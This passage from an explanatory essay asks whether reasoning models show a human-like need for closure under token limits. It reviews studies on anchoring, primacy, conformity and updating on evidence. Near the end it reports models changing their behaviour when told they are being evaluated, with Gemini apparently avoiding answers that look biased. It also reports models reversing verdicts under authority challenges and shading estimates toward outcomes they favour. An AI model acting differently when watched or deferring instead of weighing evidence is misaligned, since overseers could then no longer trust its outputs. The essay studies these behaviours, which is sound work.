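Across the whole study, models gave more than half their answers within the first two stages, despite the instruction to wait. The two reasoning models in the table, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20b, often gave wrong first answers, but by the end they were about as accurate as when they couldn't answer early, or slightly more accurate. When models could answer early, final accuracy was 10.7 points lower for Med42, a medical model without reasoning training, and 9.6 points lower for OLMo-2. Those losses could come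 from resistance to correction, though weaker models may also lose track of a case over many messages.

Fang and colleagues also report that changes from a wrong answer to a right one were up to 10.6 times as common as the reverse. That ratio alone doesn't show that a model is open to correction, because more facts should make answers more accurate anyway. The comparison with the late question is more informative. GPT-5-mini often answered before it had enough evidence, as a hurried person might, but it changed its answer when the evidence came.

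## Whether tighter limits strengthen the pull of early cues

GPT-5-mini corrected most of its hasty diagnoses once it had the rest of the facts. If premise 5 is right that tighter limits make early conclusions harder to dislodge, it would have corrected fewer of them under a tighter token limit. To test this, an experimenter would have to tighten the limit while keeping the evidence the same.

### A two-by-two experiment

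In the mock-jury experiment, noise made people with a firm opinion harder to persuade and people without one easier to persuade. An equivalent test for models would vary both the token or time limit and whether the model has reached a conclusion before contrary evidence arrives.

Suppose a model has to decide whether to hire the candidate in the manager's file. The experimenter removes the complaint from the file and lets the model reason about the rest. In half the runs, the model continues until its chain of thought concludes "hire". In the other half, the experimenter interrupts while the model is still listing facts and its forced answers still switch between hiring and rejecting. The experimenter then adds the complaint to the text, or a harmless sentence about the candidate's hobbies in some runs for comparison, and lets the model finish. The effect of the complaint is how much more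 often the model rejects the candidate after reading it than after reading the harmless sentence.

The limit has to be one that the model can register, such as an effort setting or a budget stated in the prompt.

The table shows how many percentage points the complaint might add to the rejection rate if only one cause were acting. All the numbers are invented.

| Cause | No conclusion yet, ample limit | No conclusion yet, tight limit | Concluded "hire", ample limit | Concluded "hire", tight limit |
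|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure motive | 40 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| Truncation | 40 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Lock-in | 40 | 40 | 15 | 30 |

If a model has a closure motive, a tight limit makes it seize on the complaint while it is still undecided, and the complaint's effect rises from 40 to 55 points. If the model has already decided to hire, the limit makes it freeze on that decision, and the complaint's effect falls from 30 to 15 points.

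If truncation is the only cause, the tight limit leaves the model fewer tokens for working out what the complaint implies, so the complaint's effect falls whether or not the model has reached a conclusion. The undecided runs are needed because models that had concluded "hire" would show the same fall from 30 to 15 under either explanation.

Lock-in predicts that tighter limits weaken the pull of early cues, the opposite of what pressure predicts. In Hiremath and Hiremath's commitment model, resistance grows with the amount of text that supports the first conclusion. When the complaint arrives, a reasoning model with an ample limit might have written 3,000 tokens in favour of hiring, and one with a tight limit only 300. The complaint should then have less effect under the ample limit.

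The experimenter can rule out two of these explanations by giving the model the same partial chain of thought under both limits, and the same number of tokens after the complaint. Lock-in and truncation should then produce no difference between the limits, while a closure motive should still produce one. This version needs an open-weight model so that the experimenter can edit the chain of thought.

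Even the full closure pattern would leave some doubt because, as in the mock-jury experiment, pressure might just increase reliance on whatever statement is easiest to use.

The experimenter also needs to know why an answer changed or stayed the same, since a model might change its answer only because someone seems to disagree. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore separates messages that only express doubt, such as asking whether the model is sure, from messages that supply new evidence. A model that changes its answer as readily for the first kind as for the second is deferring, regardless of its token or time limit.

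A model may keep its answer because it failed to understand the new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, checks for this by asking the model how the new information affects the conclusion and what now follows. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of one set of updates as weakening the conclusion, but answered correctly after only 20.3 per cent of those updates. If tight limits cause freezing, they should widen this gap between recognizing contrary evidence and acting on it.

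Another useful comparison is with a fresh run given the same total number of tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines experiments that cut off a chain of thought, generate several continuations, and judge the reasoning so far by how often the continuations succeed. With a larger budget, one small model's success rate on problems it had seemed unable to solve rose from 0 to 79 per cent, so a low rate may only mean that too few tokens were left. In the hiring example, a fresh run would have the whole file, including the complaint, from the start. If it rejected the candidate much more often than a run that had already concluded "hire", the earlier conclusion would be the likely reason.

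As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this two-by-two experiment with a language model. Several studies cover parts of it.

### Biases at different reasoning budgets

The study that comes closest to testing the budget itself measures biases in management decisions. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models from four companies 30 short scenarios, five for each of six biases, and collected 12,350 responses. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant addition or change of wording, such as an arbitrary number. The model answered by choosing an option on a scale. The bias score was

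s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_C and μ_T are the average options chosen in the neutral and altered versions and n is the number of options. The sign k, either +1 or −1, makes the score positive when the model shifts in the direction that people usually do. If an arbitrary number moves the average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6 / 10, or 0.16.

Kraishan found an average anchoring score of +0.163 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.111 to 0.215), and all seven models showed the effect. It did not reliably shrink as the models used more reasoning tokens, which it should have done if too little reasoning caused it.

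Two of the other biases are closer to freezing. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to stay with a course of action because one has already chosen it, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. On average, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from people on both, with overall scores of −0.070 for escalation of commitment and −0.139 for confirmation bias. With only five scenarios for each bias, neither result was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. The study found no sign of the human pattern, but its results are too weak to conclude that models are biased against their earlier commitments.

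Kraishan also compared the reasoning models with similar models that answered without reasoning. Across all six biases, the reasoning models' answers shifted slightly more, by 0.031 on average, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Tokens requested and tokens used

Kraishan asked for at most 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens, or for none at all, and recorded how many each model actually used. The averages were:

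| Tokens requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| Up to 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| Up to 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| Up to 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

All the requests went through one intermediary service, which handled the token ceilings differently depending on the company. Claude stayed below them. For GPT-5.1, the service converted them into an effort level, and all three ceilings produced the same amount of reasoning. Nothing enforced the ceilings for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, which exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79 and 52 per cent of their responses, respectively. Both also kept reasoning when given a budget of zero, and Kraishan left those responses out of the analysis.

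Kraishan tested the trend against the number of reasoning tokens each model actually generated, rather than the requested budget, because GPT-5.1 reasoned for almost the same length under three budgets that spanned an eightfold range. Each doubling of reasoning tokens changed the size of Claude's bias by only 0.003, which is indistinguishable from no change, and none of the four models became reliably less biased with more reasoning. The highest average for any scenario was about 3,400 tokens, so the result does not cover reasoning chains of tens of thousands of tokens.

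*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how reasoning changes the way models interpret words such as "some" and "or". It plots its results against the actual length of the reasoning and keeps comparisons between effort settings separate, because changing the effort level also changes the prompt. A difference between low and high effort could therefore come from the prompt's wording as well as the number of tokens.

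A more serious problem for premise 5 is that the limits in Kraishan's study were rarely tight. Claude averaged 437 tokens under a ceiling of 1,024 and never came close to the larger ceilings. The study therefore compares different amounts of reasoning. Testing the effect of pressure would require a limit that the model would have to shorten its reasoning to meet.

The sharpest contrast was between no reasoning and some reasoning, which could be compared within the same model for Claude and GPT-5.1. Claude's biases were no smaller with reasoning, and GPT-5.1's were slightly larger.

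### Anchors in the question and in the model's own estimate

Kraishan's anchors were in the question, so they could influence the answer even if the model reached no early conclusion in its chain of thought. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced how this can happen in small Qwen and Llama models. They added an irrelevant sentence, in which a slot machine showed a number, to 100 estimation questions with nine answer options each. In a control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. For one question, the right answer was 27 days and the two anchors were 15 and 49.

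All four models shifted towards the anchor, even though they replied with a single letter and no chain of thought. To find which internal connections were responsible, Owusu and colleagues ran the model on the control question but replaced its internal activity with its activity on the anchored question, except in selected connections. If the right answer then regained most of its lead over the anchor, those connections must have carried much of the effect.

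Within each model, low and high anchors worked through largely the same connections. These were mostly in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. Training the models to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most, but they stayed in roughly the same layers.

Anchoring can therefore occur without a shortage of tokens or a written conclusion to defend. In Kraishan's study, chain of thought didn't correct the effect afterwards, although in principle it could. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the average anchoring score by 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, but the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

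An estimate that the model writes early in its reasoning would be a closer parallel to seizing. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values bias their numerical estimates, reports signs that models anchor on their own first estimate. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 showed less bias when it reasoned for longer. But the models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that the study labels "bad", so the first estimate may have determined both the length of the reasoning and the final answer. This makes the apparent support for premise 5 uncertain. To find out whether length itself reduces the bias, an experimenter would have to set the length instead of letting the model choose it.

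### The order of the evidence

Models can favour whatever comes first even without reasoning. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two documents that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and measured the probability of each answer. Fitch swapped both the order of the documents and the answer each one recommended, so that a preference for a particular word could not affect the result.

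The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the test. With no other reason to prefer either answer, it would have given the first document's answer a probability of 54 to 71 per cent, depending on the wording. Labels such as "Official Guideline" and "Team Update" mattered about four times as much as order when the two favoured different documents. Because Fitch never had the model reason before answering, the study can't show whether reasoning would weaken the primacy effect or whether a tight limit would strengthen it.

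In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models with reasoning switched on and off. They gave the models results of biological experiments, varied the position of the same evidence, and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Reasoning before answering reduced the primacy effect by about 0.5 decibans, both in the original Qwen3 model and in a version trained to give better probabilities.

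A deciban is a unit for the strength of evidence, and ten of them multiply the odds by ten. Half a deciban multiplies the odds by 1.12, which moves a probability from 50 to 53 per cent. The change is in the direction premise 5 predicts, but it is tiny. The comparison is also between reasoning and no reasoning, and a model may consider the later evidence more carefully when it can write about it. The same study found that models generally changed their probabilities too much in response to new evidence. Without reasoning or extra training, Qwen3's changes were about eight times larger than they should have been.

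Reasoning doesn't always move a model far from its first view. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models were more likely to keep a prior belief when the supporting evidence came first, and that their beliefs before and after a chain of thought were highly correlated. The study suggests that reasoning often rationalizes the initial belief, but the beliefs would also be correlated if the initial one were usually reasonable.

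Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, looked only at initial answers that were wrong. They tested two Qwen models on three sets of questions, and full reasoning led to the same wrong answer in 26 to 62 per cent of these cases, depending on the model and question set. An early preference could have survived, or the model could have misunderstood the question both times, and on a question with only two options a second wrong answer has to match the first.

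Another of their results is evidence against freezing. When Qwen3-8B favoured one answer partway through its reasoning but ended with a different one, they asked it to choose between the two without telling it which was which. It picked the final answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and almost always even when the earlier one was right.

Position can also affect a model's choice without favoring what comes first. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked models to choose between options A and B in 18 dilemmas, then swapped the labels. Through Anthropic's command-line program, Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave the same letter both times in 11 dilemmas. Through the programming interface, it did so in 7 with reasoning off and 4 with reasoning on. In one dilemma the model chose B every time, whichever option had that label. Less reasoning may therefore strengthen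 biases unrelated to early evidence, and an experimenter who never swapped the options could mistake such a bias for primacy.

### How much the old evidence counts

Two models can give the same answer and still differ in how easily new evidence changes it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this with coin tosses. Someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a probability of heads of

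p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

Starting from a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is 49/66, or 0.74, after 48 heads in 64 tosses. If the next 16 tosses include only 4 heads, it should fall to 53/82, or 0.65. A model that gave the first 64 tosses the weight of only 20 would fall further, to about 0.53. One that gave them the weight of 151 would fall only to about 0.70, which looks more like freezing.

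These examples span most of the range found across nine open-weight models that answered without written reasoning. When the prompt listed the tosses one by one, the models gave 64 tosses the weight of only 20 to 53, so the earlier evidence counted for too little. When the prompt gave only the totals, the weight ranged from 9 to 151.

With reasoning switched on, three of the models wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and answered from the sum. The first 64 tosses then counted as much as 58 to 67 tosses should, close to the correct value, however the prompt presented them. A limit that left no room for this arithmetic would make these models update too little in some cases and too much in others. A closure motive, by contrast, should make a model with a settled view update less.

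When a model wrote down a wrong count, its final answer followed that count even though the original tosses were still in the prompt. This is a modest example of a model relying on its own earlier text, and it appears only when the model has enough tokens to write the count down.

### Low effort and stubborn memory

The experiment closest to the freezing half of the two-by-two design is a guessing game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026). The player chooses among four buttons. One shows red 90 per cent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show red half the time. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player has to name the biased button. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort.

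The researchers fitted a memory parameter, β, to each model's choices. When β is zero, every round counts equally. When it is positive, older rounds fade, which they call forgetful memory. When it is negative, early rounds dominate, which they call stubborn memory, and the evidence from round u has a weight of

w_u = exp[β(u − 1)].

If β is −0.2, for instance, the first round has a weight of 1 and the eleventh has a weight of about 0.14.

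High effort usually moved β closer to zero, so the models weighed early and late evidence more evenly. This supports a weak version of premise 5, that less reasoning can distort how a model weighs evidence. But the players that did badly included both stubborn and forgetful ones. A general difficulty in combining evidence would explain both errors, while a closure motive would explain only stubbornness.

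In one 15-round game, low effort produced something that looks a lot like freezing. Button C had shown red five times and green twice, and button A had shown red three times and green once. Each red makes a button 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be the biased one, and each green multiplies its chances by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The scores are therefore

- C: 1.8⁵ × 0.2² ≈ 0.76
- A: 1.8³ × 0.2 ≈ 1.17

With the other two buttons included, A has a probability of about 44 per cent and C about 29 per cent. C was the favourite until its second green, in round 11.

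At low effort, gpt-oss-20b chose C and wrote that C had come up red twice. This explanation was true of the first two rounds but left out the next five times the model had pressed C. At high effort, it listed all 15 rounds, compared the proportion of reds for each button and chose A. Its internal activity stayed closest to its usual pattern for choosing C throughout the game at low effort, but at high effort it moved to the pattern for A a few rounds after the evidence changed.

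The low-effort model may have kept its early favourite despite the later results, or it may have stopped reading the record after two rounds. Its chain of thought never mentions the later results, so there is no sign that it considered them and kept its favourite anyway. The researchers also chose this single game as an illustration, and the internal patterns don't show what caused the model's choice.

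Guiomar and colleagues could adapt their game to the two-by-two design fairly easily. They could ask only some players to name a favourite button after round 10, then show everyone the same five further rounds. If a low-effort model missed the change from C to A only after naming C, its earlier conclusion would have contributed to the error. If it missed the change either way, poor counting would be the simpler explanation.

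### Giving way to others

A few studies put models in positions similar to that of the mock jurors, who faced a partner who disagreed with them, and varied how much the models reasoned. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares six models at their default effort setting and at high effort. The model gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs of results and only at the default setting in 37, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006).

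This appears consistent with premise 5, because the models kept their positions more often when they reasoned less. But all six models also scored worse at handling conflict when effort was high, which suggests that they were giving up positions they should have kept. A test of freezing also needs cases in which the other side is right, and a tight limit rather than a default setting.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures both resistance and receptivity to a group's answers in 23 models. If models without reasoning were frozen on their own answers, reasoning should have made them more receptive and less resistant. With reasoning, resistance rose by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2 on a broad set of exam questions, though neither change was statistically significant. The improvement was concentrated in mathematics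 and the physical sciences, where a model can work out the answer itself and check the group's answers against it.

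## Where the human mechanism does and does not transfer

Need-for-closure theory explains seizing and freezing as a chain of causes. Something raises the pressure to decide, delay starts to have drawbacks, a guess becomes a belief, and the person protects that belief until something makes them willing to reconsider it. A model could resemble people at some of these steps and not at others.

| Part of the mechanism | People | Reasoning models |
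|---|---|---|
| What registers the pressure | Awareness of a deadline, but also noise, fatigue and boredom | Text in the input, or habits left by training |
| What makes delay costly | Missed deadlines, the work of thinking, discomfort at having no answer | Possibly a habit learned from training that rewarded short answers |
| What marks crystallization | A guess becomes a belief, often with more confidence | The forced answer stops changing, which shows only afterwards |
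| What protects the conclusion | Fewer alternatives in mind, and effort spent defending the belief | Earlier text that makes similar text more probable |
| What loosens it | Fear of a mistake, for instance when someone will check the judgment | New evidence, criticism, or deletion of the text |
| Whether it is a stable trait | Questionnaire scores predict some behaviour | Questionnaire scores exist, but mostly reflect a general way of responding |

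The first two rows differ because pressure of any kind, such as a token limit, can affect a model only through its input or its training. A long exam tires a student whether or not anyone mentions it. A busy server slows a model down without tiring it. A model's weights don't change as it works, so if it starts each file with an empty history, it treats the ten-thousandth just like the first.

Irrelevant text in a prompt might work a little like noise, and a very long conversation a little like fatigue, since both can make a model worse at using what it has read. But this effect would be a loss of capacity, not a sign of a wish for closure.

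Crystallization is harder to match in models. Pan and colleagues define a model's commitment to a wrong option as the first checkpoint from which that option stays in the lead. This identifies when the answer stopped changing, but not whether it had become harder to change.

An experiment in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) suggests that a model that keeps an early answer often hasn't frozen on it. The researchers took mathematics chains from a small model at the first checkpoint where its forced answer was right. At 90 of these points, they added a line in which the model appeared to admit an error and name a wrong answer as correct. When forced to answer immediately, the model gave the right answer only 32.2 per cent of the time and the planted answer 64.4 per cent of the time. Without such interference, only 100 of 2,936 chains went from an early right answer to a wrong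 final one. An answer can evidently survive because nothing in the text challenges it, even if the model couldn't defend it.

The test was hard, though. Some of the answers may still have been tentative, and the model could not check the planted claim.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that models grading other models' work keep their verdicts when someone neutrally asks them to evaluate again, but may reverse them when challenged, especially by someone claiming authority. In the mock-jury study, by contrast, people with a high need for closure and a firm opinion argued more when challenged.

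### Deleting a conclusion

A developer can delete a model's early conclusion and run the same model again on the remaining text, but people who have frozen on a judgment can't choose to forget it. A company could give a job candidate's file to a second manager, though that manager would have different habits from the first.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared deleting what came before with asking a model to disregard it. In each conversation, a user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with growing insistence, and the model replied along the way. Shnaidman then tried several remedies and measured how much probability the model still gave the wrong answer. The experiment tested seven open-weight models on two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations. A remedy succeeded if the model's answers returned almost exactly to what they had been without the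 pressure.

| Remedy | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 of 14 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| A system instruction tells the model to start afresh | 2 of 14 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaces the conversation | 12 of 14 |
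| The software deletes or cuts off the conversation | 14 of 14 |

Asking the models to ignore the pressure removed much more of its influence in some cases than in others. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.09 without pressure, 0.92 under pressure and 0.75 after the request. For Qwen2.5-7B on the other set, the figures were 0.10, 0.93 and 0.11.

The perfect score for deletion is less surprising given that these models had no memory except the text in their input. Once that text was deleted, they were answering almost the same prompt as before the pressure. This is the main difference from a person, who would still hold a judgment after losing the notes behind it.

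Deleting some of the pressure only partly removed its effect. In five combinations where the influence was especially strong, the wrong answer's probability was 0.46 higher with the full history. The increase fell to 0.28 when Shnaidman removed the two most insistent messages, and was no longer measurable when all the pressure was removed.

Shnaidman also left the conversation in place and added trusted evidence. Accuracy rose to 92.9 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent after a simple request to ignore the pressure. The evidence was unusually strong because it came from the benchmark's own answers, but the models could clearly use it despite the earlier conversation.

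The deleted text contained both the user's claims and the model's replies, so the experiment can't show how much of the influence came from the model's own conclusions. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, edited the model's own reasoning instead. They took chains of thought that had ended in a wrong answer and used another model to find a failed branch, a line of reasoning that led nowhere. They then had the original model continue from the text with the branch left in, with it removed, and with a short summary in its place.

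Removing the last failed branch raised DeepSeek-R1's share of correct continuations from 9.7 to 23.8 per cent, and removing the first failed branch raised gpt-oss-120b's from 28.1 to 36.4 per cent. Summarizing the branch instead worked nearly as well for DeepSeek-R1, but it raised gpt-oss-120b's share only to 29.5 per cent.

All these chains had failed, so deleting almost any passage might have helped a little, and Feng and colleagues didn't try removing other passages of the same length. They also found almost no relation between how early the first failed step came and whether the final answer was right. If models froze on their first idea, an early failed step should have hurt accuracy more than a late one.

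A wrong draft can interfere with a model's next attempt even after the model has rejected it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models saw a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle and judged it before trying again. Even when gpt-oss-20b correctly called the draft wrong, it did much worse than when it started without one. Models in the Nemotron family recovered better and sometimes beat their usual performance. In need-for-closure theory, people resist evidence because they still hold a belief. gpt-oss-20b had already stated that the draft was wrong, so its difficulty looks more like interference from nearby text.

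Models can also stick to answers they would not have reached themselves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models repeated wrong answers from earlier in a conversation and became more confident after seeing them, even though the researchers had picked those answers at random. This is in tension with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that Gemma held on to an answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. Both effects may exist and vary in strength with the model and the task.

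Earlier text doesn't always influence what a model writes next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes on long tasks when their history already contained mistakes, and that larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when everything in their history was wrong.

### Sampling again

Rerunning a model from the original question removes a particular early conclusion, but not the tendency to reach it. If the model's first idea about a job candidate is "hire" 80% of the time, about eight in ten fresh runs will settle on hiring early. A developer might take their agreement as confirmation when all eight have misread the same page.

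A developer can also keep the good part of a chain. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model looks for the step where its reasoning first went wrong. The software deletes everything from that step onward, and the model continues from what remains. This works only if the model can find the mistake, but the model doesn't have to correct it with the faulty text still in its context.

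Training can make a model more likely to start over without outside help. *Re²* (2026) lets the model redo its solution and rewards that choice according to how often other starts on the same question succeed. Restarting therefore earns more reward than continuing when the current start is less likely to succeed than the others.

Deleting a conclusion from a model's history doesn't undo actions the model has already taken because of it. If an agent decides to hire the candidate and sends an offer, the offer still stands after both steps are deleted, and the agent may now make plans without knowing that the offer exists. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this point in its title. Earlier repair methods usually avoided the problem by restoring the history and the environment together.

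### Primacy without a motive

A preference for early items can come from how a model processes text. In most language models, the representation of each token can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. In a list of 64 words, the first word can influence the representations of all 64, while the last can influence only its own. Early words can therefore affect the output in more ways, even when there is no reason to prefer them.

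In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 random nouns in any order. The models had never seen human writing, so they couldn't have learned a preference for first impressions from it. The correct responses were in random order, so training didn't reward the models for starting at the beginning of the list either.

The GPT-2 and Llama models, which read in one direction, still tended to begin their recall with the first words. So did a recurrent network, an older design that reads a list one item at a time. T5, whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. T5 also writes its answer one token at a time, so the difference in recall seems to come from how the models read the list rather than how they write the answer.

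Primacy appeared when the model read in one direction and the task gave every position equal importance. When Salvatore and colleagues trained the GPT-2 and Llama models to recall only the last few words, the models favoured late items instead, so reading in one direction wasn't enough by itself to produce primacy.

The researchers also disrupted the models' attention sinks, which are tokens at the start of a text that receive a large share of a model's attention despite carrying little meaning. This removed the primacy effect and made the models worse at recalling the whole list, but it didn't affect their recall of the last few words.

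*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports a primacy effect in another kind of model, also trained on an artificial memory task rather than human text. The tasks in these studies involved no deadline and no opinion to defend.

However, these models were small, and choosing which word to recall first differs greatly from judging a job candidate. The experiments show that primacy doesn't require a motive, but they don't show that reading direction caused the primacy effects in larger models, such as the effect Fitch measured in Gemma. If it did, the effect should stay about the same when the prompt states a tighter limit, whereas need-for-closure theory predicts that the effect will grow.

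### Wanting a particular answer

A model may also keep an early answer because it favours the outcome that answer would lead to. *Value Leakage* tested this with questions such as how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. If the estimate was above a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Half the prompts swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so if the bet had no effect, its estimates would fall on the good side about half the time.

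Many models' estimates fell on the good side much more often. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every estimate falls on the good side, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

Most models reasoned for longer and produced more estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side. This resembles Ditto and Lopez's experiment, in which people took longer to accept that a medical test had finished when it gave bad news. A need for any firm answer, good or bad, would make a model stop equally soon whichever side its first estimate fell on.

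The final answers show the same difference. Claude Opus 4.8's final answer stayed on the same side as its first estimate 92 per cent of the time when that estimate was on the good side, but only 52 per cent of the time when it was on the bad side. The first estimate seems to have some influence whichever side it is on, since the two rates average 72 per cent, well above half. That could be anchoring, or estimates within one chain could rely on the same guess about the number of giraffes. But the 40-point gap depends on which answer does good, which makes it a case of specific closure.

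This matters for experiments on token limits because *Value Leakage* also found less bias at higher effort settings. If an experimenter always put the good cause on the side where first estimates usually fell, bias toward that cause at low effort would look like the model sticking to its first estimate. Swapping the two causes, as the study did, prevents this confusion.

### Could training install a working equivalent?

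A defender of the comparison can point out that, in Kruglanski and Webster's theory, the strength of the need for closure depends on the benefits and drawbacks of settling a question. Training that rewards short answers also penalizes delay. If it leaves a model disposed to settle quickly and resist reopening the question, that disposition serves the same function as the human need. The comparison would then hold whether or not the model feels anything, and whether or not context anxiety or the "desperate" representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributes to the disposition.

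This argument is good for urgency but weaker for permanence, because a penalty on length doesn't reward a model for keeping an answer it has reason to think is wrong. Under the 1 − γL reward with γ at 0.0001, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens receives 0.80 and a wrong one receives nothing. If the reasoning so far gives "reject" a 70 per cent chance of being right and "hire" 30 per cent, the reward averages 0.56 for "reject" and 0.24 for "hire". The length penalty is the same for both, so the model does best by choosing the more probable answer, regardless of which it thought of first.

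The penalty can still discourage a model from working out what new evidence means. Suppose "hire" has a 60 per cent chance of being right when a complaint appears, and the model needs another 500 tokens to understand the complaint. Answering now gives an expected reward of 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The reward for a correct answer after 2,500 tokens is 0.75, so continuing is better only if it raises the chance of being right above 64 per cent. With γ at 0.0003, the reward for a correct answer is only 0.40 now and 0.25 later, so that chance must rise above 96 per cent. A severe penalty could therefore train a model to leave complaints unexamined, which might look much like freezing in practice.

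Training under a token limit shouldn't teach the model to defend its conclusion, as some of the mock jurors did, because arguing would use tokens and gain nothing. But training doesn't always produce exactly the behaviour the reward favours. A model might, for example, learn never to reopen a question once it has written an answer, even when changing the answer would take only a few tokens.

An experiment could look for such a habit by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one is penalized for length. The experimenter would then add contrary evidence to the same partial chains of thought for both copies, some still undecided and others already settled. The evidence would come with its implications already worked out, so that ignoring it would save almost no tokens. If it influenced the penalized copy less than the other copy in the settled chains, but more in the undecided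 ones, the functional argument would have real support.

The penalized copy should also respond the same way to other pressures, such as a request to be decisive, because in the human theory different pressures raise the same need. A habit that appears only when the prompt mentions tokens would be much narrower. The need in people also rises and falls with circumstances, so a disposition fixed by training would be closer to a trait. An effort setting that turned the disposition up and down would better match the temporary state. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run these tests.

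### Does accountability work on models?

Tired students gave more weight to early information than other students did, but not when Webster and colleagues made them accountable for their judgments. In need-for-closure theory, this is because accountability makes people afraid of making a mistake. If a model has a working equivalent of the need for closure, telling it that someone will check its judgment should similarly reduce the weight it gives to early information.

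The nearest tests measure other behaviour, such as how often models mention hints in their reasoning. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), prompts contained hints about the answer. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they mentioned these hints only from 20.7 to 21.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. Admitting to the use of a hint is different from weighing late evidence fairly, so we can infer little about freezing from this result.

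A notice had a much larger effect in *Value Leakage*. When the prompt began with a statement that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, bias fell in almost all the models tested. It nearly disappeared for Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning Gemini landed on the bad side more often than not. Greater care should bring bias towards zero but not past it, so the negative result suggests that Gemini was avoiding the answer that would look biased.

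Other instructions tell the model what to look for, as when Kraishan had models restate the numbers in the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compared three ways of reducing bias in models that grade answers. The most broadly effective one had the model criticize its first verdict for a named bias and then judge again. The accountable students had no such hint. They knew only that they would have to explain themselves, so they had to work out what they might have missed.

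The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. People who don't know what their audience thinks tend to examine the evidence more carefully, but people who do know often just adopt the audience's view. Models that reverse a verdict when an authority challenges it might respond to any mention of an expert reviewer by deferring in the same way, and an experimenter could mistake this for open-mindedness.

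A fair test would therefore mention a reviewer without suggesting what the reviewer believes or which bias to avoid. The experimenter would present the candidate's file in both orders, under tight and ample limits, with and without this notice. If the notice works on a model for the same reason as on people, a tighter limit should increase the primacy effect more when the notice is present, as Kruglanski and Freund predicted for people who feared evaluation. If the notice only makes the model more thorough, there is no particular reason to expect this pattern.

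### Closure questionnaires for models

Some studies have given models the Need for Closure Scale. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires, including the 41-item version of the scale. Each request contained one statement, and the model had to reply with a number.

The researchers scored each model on each questionnaire and looked for patterns across all the scores. A single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the differences between models. Its correlation with the closure score was 0.913 in absolute value (the sign is arbitrary here), so it accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in closure scores. The remaining 17 per cent must include some noise as well as anything specific to closure.

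The component correlates just as strongly with questionnaires on empathy (0.946) and mindfulness (0.938), so it doesn't seem to be a need for closure that affects everything else. Plisiecki and colleagues think it partly reflects how readily a model attributes inner experiences to itself, and partly its tendency to give socially desirable answers. Both are more likely to come from what developers train models to say about themselves than from how models handle evidence.

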